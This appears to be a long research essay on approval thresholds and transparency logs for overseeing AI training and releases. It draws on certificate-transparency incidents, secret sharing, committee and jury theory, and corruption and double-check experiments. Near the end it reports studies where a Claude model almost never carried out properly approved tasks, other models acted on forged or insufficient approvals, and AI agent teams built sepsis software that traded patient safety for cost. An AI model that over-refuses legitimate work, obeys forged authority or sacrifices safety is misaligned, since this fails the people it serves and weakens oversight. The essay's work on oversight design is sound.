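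Perincic gives Fina's explanation in *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*. Staff testing the live system entered addresses that weren't theirs. Fina's internal reviewers checked a sample of customers' certificates but left out test certificates. Perincic says the private keys never left Fina and staff destroyed them. Cloudflare cannot verify this, but it found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

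The Croatian supervisor asked for an outside audit, and Fina hired a firm that had never audited it before. The audit was due to start on 15 December 2025. Fina also stopped issuing test certificates of this kind and set up automatic format checks, which it had lacked. Mozilla had little leverage because Firefox had never trusted Fina. When a Mozilla manager asked exactly how staff had approved test certificates, Fina did not answer for more than a month.

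Cloudflare calls the detection "a lucky one". Most software that uses services like 1.1.1.1 doesn't require certificates to be logged, so it could have accepted Fina's certificates even if they had never appeared in a log.

The difference between four days and eighteen months came mainly from who was watching the logs. Google was checking for certificates in its own name, and it could enforce its demands because it also makes Chrome. Two cases are too few to show how often logs catch false certificates, and both seem to have involved careless testing rather than attacks. An attacker who needs a certificate for only an hour might finish the attack before anyone reads the log.

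### Making the log a condition of issuance

Since 15 June 2026, Google has required the CAs that Chrome trusts to log every precertificate before they issue the certificate. The American CA DigiCert responded by logging all its public website certificates, including test certificates, the kind involved in the Symantec and Fina incidents. It no longer lets customers opt out. The rule would not have applied to Fina, because Chrome did not trust it.

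Monitoring services also have to keep up with changes in log technology. While a newer type of log was coming into use, Chrome required each certificate to appear in at least one log of the older type as well. DeBlasio (2025) explains in *Discussion* that services unable to read the new logs would otherwise have missed some certificates. Google's current policy no longer includes this requirement.

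A bigger change would merge logging with issuance. Signatures designed to withstand quantum computers are much larger than today's, and sending several with each certificate would slow connections. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) proposes that a CA instead put its certificates in a public Merkle tree and sign only the tree's head, which might cover millions of certificates. Each website would send browsers a proof that its certificate is in the tree. A certificate outside the tree would have no such proof and would not work. Google plans to start with existing log operators in early 2027 and bring in other CAs from the third quarter.

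Under this plan, organisations that want to become CAs could first prove themselves as "mirroring cosigners", which appears to mean keeping a copy of another operator's tree and signing its heads as a witness. *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026) announced that Chrome would take applications for test cosigners from July 2026. According to slides from transparency.dev, the first experiment, run by Chrome and Cloudflare, was designed without outside witnesses, and Chrome's own servers were to check the log's consistency.

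Google is also exploring ways to publish the evidence that an applicant controls a domain, so that anyone can repeat the check. At present, a stranger who sees a certificate for example.com in a log usually can't tell whether the site's owner asked for it. With the evidence, strangers as well as owners could find wrongly issued certificates.

### Who would watch a log of training approvals

Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could record any kind of data, so an AI developer could log each approval of a training run or release. But it would be harder to find someone who could recognise a bad entry than it is with certificates. Google's staff knew that the google.com precertificate was wrong because Google had not requested it. As with a CA's approval records, the approvers' names would not show whether anyone had studied the plan. Members of the public might be harmed if the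 model proved dangerous, but they would have nothing to compare the entry with.

People checking the log might catch forged, missing and backdated approvals, but not an honest approval of a dangerous model. An approver, or an outside evaluator whose report a log entry cites, could watch for their own name and object to any consent they had not given. A cloud company could compare the large jobs on its computers with the approvals in the log. A regulator could check that each approval came before the run began.

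They would also need a way to handle runs that are never logged. Browsers reject unlogged certificates, but a training job on the developer's own computers will run whether or not anyone has logged it. The nearest equivalent would be software that refuses to start a large job without a timestamp from a log, and outsiders would need assurance that the developer had not disabled this check.

Trade secrets are a more manageable problem. The developer could publish the date, the type of decision, the approvers' signatures and a hash of the full file, and keep the file itself private. It should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, if the file were a short, standard form, a competitor who knew everything in it except the number of chips could try every plausible number until the hash matched. The dates and the number of entries would still reveal something about the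 company's plans. Delaying publication would protect those plans, but it would also delay any warning of a problem.

In the Symantec case, Google similarly wanted a public account of what had gone wrong but let the company keep its detailed plan for fixing the problem confidential. Outsiders could still examine the faulty certificates. A log of hashes would show them only that a file existed on a certain date, so someone would need the right to open the files. That person would be doing an auditor's job, with the advantage that any change the developer made to a file after an accident would be detectable.

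## What theory says about thresholds, shared errors and shared incentives

A log can show who signed an approval, and cryptography can also make it impossible to produce the approval until enough people take part. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which any six of eleven scientists must be able to open a cabinet, but no group of five can. With ordinary padlocks, every possible group of five must be blocked by a lock that none of them can open, which requires 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist. Shamir's method enforces the same rule with one number per person.

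### Splitting a key

Suppose the secret key is 5 and any two of three officers should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random number, here 3, and uses it as the slope of a line, f(x) = 5 + 3x. The officers receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Two points determine a line, so any two officers can recover the key. For officers 1 and 3, the line rises by 6 in two steps, or 3 per step, and subtracting 3 from 8 gives f(0) = 5, the key.

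One officer alone has a single point, and many lines pass through it. Shamir's scheme works modulo a prime number, here 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17, because with ordinary whole numbers officer 3 could narrow down the secret. Officer 3 would know that 14 is the secret plus three times some whole number, so the secret would have to be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. Modulo 17, a secret of 0 also fits, because a slope of 16 gives 48 at x = 3, and 48 leaves a remainder of 14. Exactly one slope fits each of the 17 possible secrets, so officer 3's share leaves all of them equally likely, however powerful the officer's computer is.

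For a higher threshold m, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that takes m points to determine, such as a parabola when m is three. The dealer can also regularly replace the shares without changing the key, which stops a thief from gradually collecting enough shares to calculate it. With a new slope of 9, the officers' shares become 14, 6 and 15. A thief who stole officer 1's old share last year and officer 2's new one today would calculate a key of 10, which is wrong.

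The officers can combine their shares in a signing device. In Shamir's example, a company's device reads three executives' cards, rebuilds the key, signs a cheque and destroys the copy. The device briefly holds the whole key, so someone who had tampered with it could keep the key.

A threshold signature avoids this because nobody rebuilds the key. In the example, officers 1 and 2 could recover the key as 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. Suppose that signing a document meant multiplying the key by a number computed from the document, say 4. Officer 1 calculates 4 × 2 × 8 = 64, which leaves 13, and officer 2 calculates −4 × 11 = −44, which leaves 7. These add up to 20, which leaves 3, the same result as multiplying the whole key by 4. In a real scheme, each officer also mixes in a one-time random number so that the partial result doesn't reveal the share. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST)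 Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a scheme of this kind. According to *FROST Threshold Signatures*, an interactive explainer, the officers exchange commitments in one round and partial signatures in the next, and the result looks exactly like a signature made by one person.

That is convenient for existing software, but it hides who approved. Alternatively, each approver can sign the same file with a separate key. Whoever relies on the approval keeps a list of the n public keys and counts the valid signatures. This takes more space and everyone has to know the rule, but it records who approved, which would suit a log of AI approvals better.

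All three methods prove that someone used at least m keys, but not that m different people controlled them, since one person may hold three cards. Like the names in a CA's records, they also can't show whether anyone read the file or decided independently.

### Counting mistakes

If each approver passes a bad request with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, an m-of-n panel passes it with probability

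P = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = m to j = n.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. If p is 10%, the chance that exactly three people on a 3-of-5 panel make the mistake is 10 × 0.001 × 0.81, or 0.81%. Adding the chances that four or five people make it gives a total of 0.86%.

The approvers might also make some mistakes together, called common-cause errors, for example because they all read the same flawed test report. Suppose that in a fifth of cases all five share one judgement, which is wrong 10% of the time. Those cases add 0.2 × 10% = 2% to the share of bad requests approved. In the other four-fifths, where the approvers err independently, the error rate is 0.86%, which adds 0.8 × 0.86%, or about 0.7%. The total is about 2.7%.

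Approvers can also refuse good requests. The last column of the table assumes that each does so 10% of the time, independently.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Bad requests passed, independent mistakes | Bad requests passed, one-fifth shared judgement | Good requests blocked, independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 35% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 8.5% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 2.7% | 0.86% |
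| 4 | 0.05% | 2.04% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.00% | 41% |

If a fifth of judgements are common to all approvers, no threshold reduces the share of bad requests approved below 2%. Moving from 3-of-5 to 5-of-5 lowers that share from 2.7% to 2.0% but blocks a great many good requests. Keeping 3-of-5 and halving the proportion of common judgements lowers it to 1.8% and blocks fewer good requests than 3-of-5 did originally. A developer would therefore gain more from giving approvers different evidence than from requiring more of them to agree. The one-fifth figure is only an illustration. If all five approvers rely entirely on one report, they approve 10% of bad requests under every threshold.

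### Choosing the threshold

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, use this formula to work out how many approvals an organisation should require. The number rises when bad projects are more common, or when a bad project loses more relative to what a good one earns. A simple majority is best when members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, and a project picked at random would break even on average.

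If nine in ten requests to the five approvers in the table are good, then by Sah and Stiglitz's formula, 3-of-5 is the best rule when a bad approval does between 1 and 81 times as much harm as a good one does good. 4-of-5 is best from 81 to 6,561 times, and 5-of-5 is best above that. Nobody can estimate the harm from a dangerous model precisely, but these ranges are so wide that a rough guess may be enough to choose the rule.

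Shared judgement does not change the boundaries between these three rules, because a higher threshold makes no difference when everyone votes the same way. But it greatly lowers the level of harm at which approval is still justified. If the approvers are independent, a unanimous vote justifies approval until the harm reaches about 531,000 times the benefit. If they share one judgement in a fifth of cases, no threshold justifies approval once the harm exceeds about 400 times the benefit, and the developer would do better to refuse every request until it had improved its checks. Shared errors therefore matter most when a mistake would be catastrophic.

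Sah and Stiglitz also compare committees with two other arrangements. In a hierarchy, a project goes up a chain and any level can stop it. In a polyarchy, it goes from one unit to the next until one accepts it. These amount to n-of-n and 1-of-n approval, but they need fewer reviews than a committee in which everyone examines everything. A five-level hierarchy in the example would average 1.1 reviews for a bad request and 4.1 for a good one, while a committee would always need five. The process takes longer, though, because the reviews happen one after another.

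*The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on the two forms, concludes that they are usually inefficient, so requiring everyone's consent, or only one person's, is seldom the best threshold. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, cautions against expecting more decision-makers to eliminate error. Engineers can in theory build a completely reliable system from unreliable parts, but only with infinitely many parts, at infinite cost, and only if the parts fail independently.

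Two further assumptions of the model matter for AI. The first is that members send only a yes or a no, so a reviewer's specific worry about an AI model never reaches the others. The second is that members all want the same outcome and differ only in judgement.

### How approvers respond to the rule

How people vote may depend on the threshold, even when they share the same goal. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argue that juries can convict more innocent people when conviction requires unanimity than when it requires a majority.

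The same reasoning applies to a 5-of-5 release decision. Suppose each approver privately sees a signal that is right 90% of the time, and yours is a warning. Your vote matters only if the other four approve, because otherwise the request fails. If they voted on what they saw, their four good signals outweigh your warning, so it makes sense for you to approve. But the others can reason the same way, and then their approvals are weaker evidence that they saw good signals.

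These pressures balance when each approver sometimes ignores a warning. If good and bad requests are equally common and the two mistakes are equally harmful, an approver who sees a warning approves anyway about half the time. The panel then passes 5% of bad requests and blocks 23% of good ones. In a 3-of-5 panel, members have no reason to ignore what they saw, and both error rates fall to 0.86%.

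The effect is weaker when a bad approval does more harm. If it does ten times as much harm as a wrong refusal, approvers ignore a warning 22% of the time and pass 0.24% of bad requests. A 4-of-5 rule still does better, passing 0.05% of bad requests and blocking fewer good ones.

Sah and Stiglitz considered strategic voting ten years before Feddersen and Pesendorfer and found conditions under which it made no difference. That result depends on members being able to vote only with or against their evidence. Sah and Stiglitz excluded the option of always voting yes, because an organisation that wanted such votes could save money by having fewer members. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors can ignore their evidence, which weakens the unanimity rule.

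Coughlan's reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000), adds mistrials and limited discussion to the model. For each, Coughlan finds conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity performs better than the alternatives. Mistrials help because a lone dissenter forces a new trial instead of acquitting the defendant. A juror's vote can then matter whether the others favour acquittal or conviction, so the juror no longer has a one-sided reason to vote to convict. An AI developer could copy this by sending a refused model back for more tests instead of cancelling it. Discussion helps because a juror who has heard the others' evidence doesn't have to guess it from the voting rule.

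*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested groups of three and six people, with and without discussion. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. The theory was less accurate about the groups' decisions. Feddersen said in Chen (2002), *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

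Approvers may also put in less effort when they know that others are checking. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) examines the rush to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. It gives three reasons why more guards might reduce security: this "social shirking", overcompensation, and common-mode error (another name for common-cause error).

In a guard force, common-mode error includes the danger that a new guard is a traitor. If one guard in a hundred would help a thief, the chance of employing at least one traitor is about 10% at a site with ten guards and about 18% at a site with twenty. An approval threshold stops a lone traitor from approving a release but not from copying the weights, so adding approvers who can download the model makes theft more likely.

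Shirking can cancel the benefit of an extra reviewer. Suppose one careful reviewer misses 10% of dangerous plans, while two reviewers who rely on each other might each miss 35%. Even if their mistakes are independent and both must approve, the pair will pass 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12%, which is worse than the careful reviewer alone. The pair does better only if each misses less than about 32%.

Overcompensation means taking bigger risks because the safeguards seem strong. In the table's example with shared judgement, replacing one approver with a 3-of-5 panel cuts the share of dangerous runs that pass from 10% to 2.7%. A developer that felt safe enough to propose four times as many dangerous runs would lose the whole benefit.

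Bunn replied to Sagan in 2004 in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. He added other possible harms, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team, and cited interviews with guards as some evidence that such harms were occurring at American plants. But he pointed out that these arguments show only that a site should think carefully about the number of guards. They don't show that more guards would bring no substantial benefit, and Sagan had acknowledged this.

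In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. The simulation shows that these effects are possible under its assumptions, but not how large they would be at a real plant or on a panel that approves AI training runs and releases.

### When approvers gain from a yes

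Shamir recommends threshold schemes for groups of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests". The executives in his example make good keyholders because each has a reason to stop the others from stealing. The officers who hold cards for the DNS root must come from organisations separate from the root's operators. The approvers at an AI company may have much more in common, such as owning shares in the company, working towards the same launch date and reporting to the same manager.

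Suppose an outsider wants to bribe a panel to approve a model that its members know is dangerous, and approving it would cost each member the equivalent of $1 million in guilt, lost reputation and legal risk. The bribes must total at least $3 million for a 3-of-5 panel and at least $5 million for a 5-of-5 panel, so in this case a higher threshold helps by making bribery more expensive.

Now suppose that each member's shares will rise by $400,000 if the company releases the model. The outsider then needs to pay each member only the remaining $600,000, or $1.8 million for three members. If each member's shares will rise by $1.2 million, every member gains from approving the release without a bribe, and a threshold of five is no better than three. In practice, approvers are seldom certain that a model is dangerous, which makes the temptation worse, because they are sure to gain from a release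 but lose only if something goes wrong and others blame them.

Raising m does help if it brings in someone without such a stake. On a panel of three employees and two outsiders, the employees can meet a 3-of-5 threshold alone, but a 4-of-5 threshold requires at least one outsider. In general, a panel needs at least n − m + 1 people without a stake to guarantee that any m approvals include one of theirs. Outsiders can have distorted incentives too. A competitor may gain from delay, and a regulator may get more blame for an accident than for holding up a useful model.

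*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) analyses bribery inside an organisation. An employer hires a supervisor to check on a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the worker's task was easier than claimed, and can either report it or hide it. The worker will pay to keep it hidden. To prevent this, the employer has to offer the supervisor a reward for reporting at least as large as the worker's best bribe.

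By the same logic, an AI developer would have to pay a safety reviewer for finding a serious problem, and pay enough to cover any loss on the reviewer's shares. Two assumptions in Tirole's model make this hard to apply to AI. The supervisor in the model can hide proof but can't invent it, whereas a reviewer of an AI model often has only a suspicion, and a bonus for suspicions would encourage exaggeration. The employer in the model also wants to know the truth, but if a company gains from a release, its managers may not want to pay anyone to find reasons against it. The reward, or the threat of punishment, would then have to come from outside the company.

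Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add the possibility that the worker pays the supervisor to stop looking, which leaves no hidden proof to discover later. They find that the employer can ignore this risk if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. A CA's automatic domain check fits that description well, but a search for dangerous behaviour in a new model may take weeks and find nothing conclusive.

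### Reading a unanimous vote

Unanimity is less reassuring when someone may have influenced the whole panel. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* starts from the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court that tried capital cases with 23 or 71 judges. Under Talmudic law, a unanimous vote to convict acquitted the accused.

Dewan argues that a ruler who controls a court will make it convict unanimously, whatever the facts, whereas free judges sometimes disagree. A lone dissent is therefore evidence that the judges were free. The same argument applies to approving a model. If five free approvers are each right 90% of the time, a four-to-one vote for approval is 729 times as likely when the model is safe as when it is dangerous, and a unanimous vote for approval is 59,049 times as likely. But if there is a 1% chance that someone has dictated the result, the ratio for the unanimous vote falls to about 59.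 Once the chance of control exceeds about 0.08%, the unanimous vote is weaker evidence that the model is safe than the split vote.

A ratio of 59 still favours approval, so it would justify a refusal only if a dangerous release would do far more harm than a safe one would do good. A dishonest manager who knew about such a rule could also ask one approver to record a mild objection. Dewan argues that false dissent is hard to arrange when judges have to give reasons on the record, but this seems less true of five colleagues than of 71 judges. A larger panel is harder to capture, which is how Dewan explains the use of bigger courts for graver charges.

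Dewan limits the argument to panels that someone has forced to agree. A ruler can instead appoint a reliable majority and let the minority dissent. The votes then look normal, so counting them does not reveal the ruler's control. The defence is to give members fixed terms and the panel a jurisdiction that nobody can quietly remove. An AI company that chooses its own approvers could most easily control them by appointment, so rules on who appoints and dismisses them may matter more than the threshold.

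### Several developers, each with its own panel

Even a perfect approval panel at one company does not bind its competitors. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all mean well and can each take some action alone. Each member estimates, with random error, whether the action would do good. The action goes ahead if even one member is too optimistic, so larger groups take harmful actions more often.

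When several developers could each publish the weights of a similar dangerous model, the decision works like 1-of-n approval, because one developer's approval is enough for release. If there are five developers and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the model safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one will publish. If each developer instead requires approval from three of five panel members, who each have the same 10% error rate and judge independently, the chance falls to about 4%. It is about 13% if the members of each panel share one judgement in a fifth of cases.

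Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that members should defer to the group, for example by pooling their evidence or abiding by a vote. The proposal is most convincing when everyone wants the same result. A developer that holds back while a rival launches may lose customers and investors, so it has a reason to doubt the group's judgement even when the group is right. Deference can also lead to a worse decision when the lone optimist has better evidence than everyone else.

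Like a panel, the remedy depends on the developers' mistakes being independent. If all five developers rely on the same faulty safety test, they will all publish or all hold back. The chance of a harmful release is then 10% instead of 41%, and a vote would not change it.

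## Experiments on two-person checks

Anti-corruption guides often recommend the "four-eyes principle", which requires at least two people to take part in a decision. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found no previous empirical evidence for this advice and tested it at the University of Munich.

### Two officials and one bribe

The experiment had 192 participants and lasted ten rounds. In each round, a briber had 12 units of money, worth 5 cents each, and could send some of it to an official. The experimenter tripled the amount sent. An official who accepted the bribe could either do nothing in return or do the briber a favour, which cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and took 24 from outsiders. The outsiders were either other participants or the charity Doctors without Borders. The instructions never mentioned bribery.

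In some sessions, two officials decided together. They first voted separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's vote and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could chat for a minute. The deal failed unless both consented in the end, so each official had a veto, as in any 2-of-2 approval.

Officials deciding alone completed the corrupt deal 25% of the time. Pairs completed it 47% of the time when each official received as much as a lone official would have, and 42% of the time when they split the money. If two officials with the lone officials' 25% rate had voted independently, both would have agreed to the deal about 6% of the time. If the two had always wanted the same thing, the rate would have been 25%.

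The increase came from pairs that began by disagreeing. In the sessions with a 47% success rate, both officials initially voted for the deal in only about 24% of cases, so if the first votes had been final, pairs would have been about as corrupt as individuals. But in 73% of the initial disagreements, the official who had voted against the corrupt deal later agreed to it. In the sessions with a split bribe, this happened in 53% of initial disagreements. Participants knew they could vote again, so they might have voted differently if the first vote had been binding.

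Schikora sorted the officials' chat messages into 132 statements. About 12% mentioned the harm to others, while 56% argued for ways to earn more from the briber over the ten rounds. When one official mentioned the harm, an argument for profit usually followed in the same conversation, and most of those conversations ended in corruption.

Schikora's measure is imperfect because it counted a deal as failed when a lone official kept a bribe and gave nothing in return, which is still dishonest. Pairs did better partly by keeping a profitable relationship going. They rewarded large bribes more often than individuals did, and small ones slightly less often. The sample was also small, with 28 pairs of officials.

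*The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student's seminar paper, describes an experiment by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch that applied the rule to the bribers instead. The rule made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Schikora's game was also repeated, so repetition alone doesn't explain why the second person helped in one experiment and did harm in the other. One possible reason is that bribers risk their own money before knowing whether they will get anything for it, which gives a cautious partner a good argument against bribing.

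Horten's own experiment compared pairs of bribe-takers who could communicate with pairs who could not, and found no significant effect of communication. This casts some doubt on whether the chat itself corrupted Schikora's officials. They had seen each other's votes before they could chat, and that may have been enough to change some minds.

### Partners who profit from the same lie

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, studied pairs who could lie without risk of being caught. One partner rolled a die in private and reported the number. The other saw the report, rolled in private and reported a number. If the two numbers matched, each partner earned that number in euros. Otherwise, neither earned anything. Each pair played 20 rounds.

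Weisel and Shalvi ran the game with 20 pairs under each of several pay rules, and had 36 people play both roles alone. Nobody could tell whether a particular report was false, but honest players' reports would match only about one time in six.

| Arrangement | Average matches in 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Honest play (expected) | 3.3 |
| One person plays both roles | 11.0 |
| Both partners earn the matching number | 16.3 |
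| Second partner earns €1 for any match | 12.2 |
| Second partner earns €1 whether or not the numbers match | 8.3 |

Pairs lied most when both partners gained equally from the lie. Half of the second partners in that arrangement reported a match in all 20 rounds. That group included all five whose partner reported a six every time and five of the other fifteen, which suggests that one partner's open lying encouraged the other to lie.

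Paying the second partner a fixed amount roughly halved the number of matches, and paying the first partner a fixed amount instead had about the same effect. But even second partners who gained nothing from a match reported more than twice as many matches as chance would produce, apparently as a favour to the other player. In another version of the dice game, pairs lied at least as much as individuals even when one member was paid separately to monitor the other. Removing a reviewer's stake in a decision seems to help in some settings, but it doesn't reliably make the reviewer an effective check.

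Weisel and Shalvi repeated the two main arrangements in the United Kingdom and again found more matches when both partners profited from them. Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017) ran an independent replication of the shared-profit arrangement in *The collaborative roots of corruption?*. According to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, the result was similar but the effect was smaller, which Wouda and colleagues attributed partly to differences between the participants. FORRT's *The collaborative roots of corruption*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as "mixed". That label deserves little weight because FORRT took it from the abstract, which is a single sentence on the importance of context.

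*Collaborative Dishonesty: A Meta-Analytic Review* (2021) draws on a much larger body of evidence, combining 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants. Its lead author, Leib, writes in *Scientific American* that dishonesty is contagious within groups and that groups are more honest when they believe their lies harm others. Schikora's officials knew they were harming others and still approved many deals, so awareness of harm isn't always enough to prevent dishonesty.

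People may also dislike a colleague who checks on them. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) assigned participants leaders who could verify their reports of their own performance. Participants could cheat for money, and they judged leaders who checked less often to be more moral, trustworthy and competent. They also trusted those leaders with more money in a later game. In a second study, leaders benefited from checking less when the cheating was collaborative, but not when it came at their expense. A reviewer who wants to stay on good terms with a product team would have a similar reason not to check too closely.

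Unlike executives, these participants were strangers playing for small sums, and in the experiments by Schikora and by Weisel and Shalvi, nobody would ever question them about their choices. An executive who approves the release of a dangerous model may face a lawsuit and public blame, which should encourage caution. But executives may also gain far more from a release, and they have to go on working together. Doubling the pay in the British dice game didn't change how much people lied, but the highest prize was only £12.

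The dice player also knows when a report is false, but executives may sincerely believe that a doubtful model is safe, especially if they want to release it. The games therefore resemble approvers hiding a known problem more than approvers misjudging the evidence.

### Checking a dose

Hospitals use two-person checks mainly to catch honest mistakes. Before giving a child medicine, a nurse may have to ask a colleague to check the drug and the dose.

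In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without knowing the first nurse's answer, and then they compare. In a primed check, the second nurse already knows the first nurse's answer. Suppose a doctor prescribes 5 mg and a nurse misreads it as 50. If the nurse holds out a syringe and asks, "Fifty milligrams?", a colleague may look at the syringe, see that it contains 50 mg and agree. A colleague who starts from the prescription will get 5 mg and notice the discrepancy. Neither kind of check protects against a common-cause error, such as handwriting so bad that both nurses misread it.

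In practice, independent checks may be very rare. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review from 2026, cites an observational study by Westbrook and colleagues at a children's hospital in Sydney. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses, but nurses did one for only 36 (1%). They did a primed check for 92.5% and an incomplete check or none for the rest.

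The required double-checks made no visible difference to the error rate. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without one. An error meant any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, whether or not it endangered the child. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher.

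When a check was optional, the error rate was 29 per 100 doses if nurses asked for one and 37 if they didn't. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask, perhaps because they were unsure, and a second person who hears a real doubt has a reason to look carefully. However, the study was observational, so the checks weren't assigned at random. Nurses who chose to check were also less likely to be multitasking, and adjusting for such differences may not completely remove their effect. Nurses performed only 43 independent checks, too few to show whether such checks prevent errors.

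The wider evidence is also limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, found thirteen studies, three of them of good quality. Only one of those three linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors. Another found no significant link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the thirteen studies measured harm to patients.

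In the good-quality study without a significant result, experimenters randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to single or double checking in a simulation with two planted errors. Double checking raised the share who noticed a wrong dose from 9% to 33%, and the share who noticed a wrong drug from 54% to 100%. The differences were large, but the sample was small and the two groups handled different drugs, one of which may have made nurses more careful.

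A much larger trial from 1992 covered 129,234 doses on geriatric wards. Errors fell from about 3.0 per 1,000 doses with single checking to 2.1 with double-checking. Koyama and colleagues rate its quality as only fair, partly because some kinds of error were found only if staff reported them. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient-safety organisation, replied to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*. It agreed that good studies were lacking but defended the judicious use of independent checks. That position is reasonable, since researchers have hardly tested independent checks in hospitals.

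The Sydney hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, and each double-check took the second nurse more than six minutes. Keeping the checks independent is hard at that pace. An AI developer approves far fewer frontier training runs and releases, so it could give a second team the model and the raw test results and have that team write down its conclusion before reading the first team's. But both teams could still miss the same problem, because they can't look up whether a model is safe the way nurses can look up a dose.

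Reviewers also have to pay attention. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, a 2018 experiment, people watched an automated system for failures. Those who shared the task with a partner and expected no individual feedback made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, so the pair did no better than one person. When people expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and pairs found more failures than one person did. A robot partner can have a similar effect. Gizmodo reported that in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), people inspecting circuit boards spotted fewer defects if they believed that a competent robot had already checked them.

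An AI developer could give its approvers individual feedback by occasionally planting a known flaw in a review file and recording who finds it. Otherwise the developer would have little to grade them on, because it may not learn for years, if ever, whether a release was a mistake.

### AI agents that act on approvals

In two studies from 2026, language models replace people. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how models act on signed approvals. In their example, a model has to decide whether to pay a $100 expense claim. It sees a message saying that a manager approved the claim, but it doesn't see the official record. The model can request payment, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. The experimenters ran each task twice with identical text, once when the message was true and once when it was false.

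Under a 2-of-3 approval rule, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 requested the action in only 0.8% of cases where the claim was true. An agent like this would almost never carry out a company's properly approved work. Zhu and colleagues describe this only as a possible drawback of the rule and don't establish its cause. The model had no way to verify the claim and had a cautious alternative, so rarely requesting the action may have been sensible.

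Meta's Llama 4 Maverick behaved very differently in a separate test. It completed every true task, including those under the 2-of-3 rule, and acted on every false claim once enough signers were dishonest. Zhu and colleagues chose Llama for this test partly because it had behaved as expected in a pilot, so its results are weak evidence about other models.

The researchers also tested models with approvals that did not satisfy the rules. Llama requested the action in 54% of these cases and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super in 52%, but ordinary software that verified the signatures blocked every request. The software would still accept a false claim if it had enough valid signatures.

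The models in this study were in the position of an AI agent that starts a training run after the approvers have signed, and did not approve anything themselves. The tasks were synthetic, but the results are a good reason to have ordinary software count the signatures instead of asking a language model whether the approval looks sufficient.

### AI teams in which nobody checks the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model, one manager and eight programmers. The main task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

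No software could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would therefore cost an average of at least $1,445 per test patient, even if the software never treated anyone unnecessarily.

The teams gave up more safety than the single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and between 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted the gap on one task from the gap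 on the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues then required a reviewer to approve each programmer's work before the programmer could finish. They tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and a manager who reviewed everyone, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of the six arrangements reliably closed the gap.

Teams did best when the manager both wrote a safety specification for the whole system and made one programmer the safety lead, with responsibility for the finished product and permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the single agent's level of safety. It did the same on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

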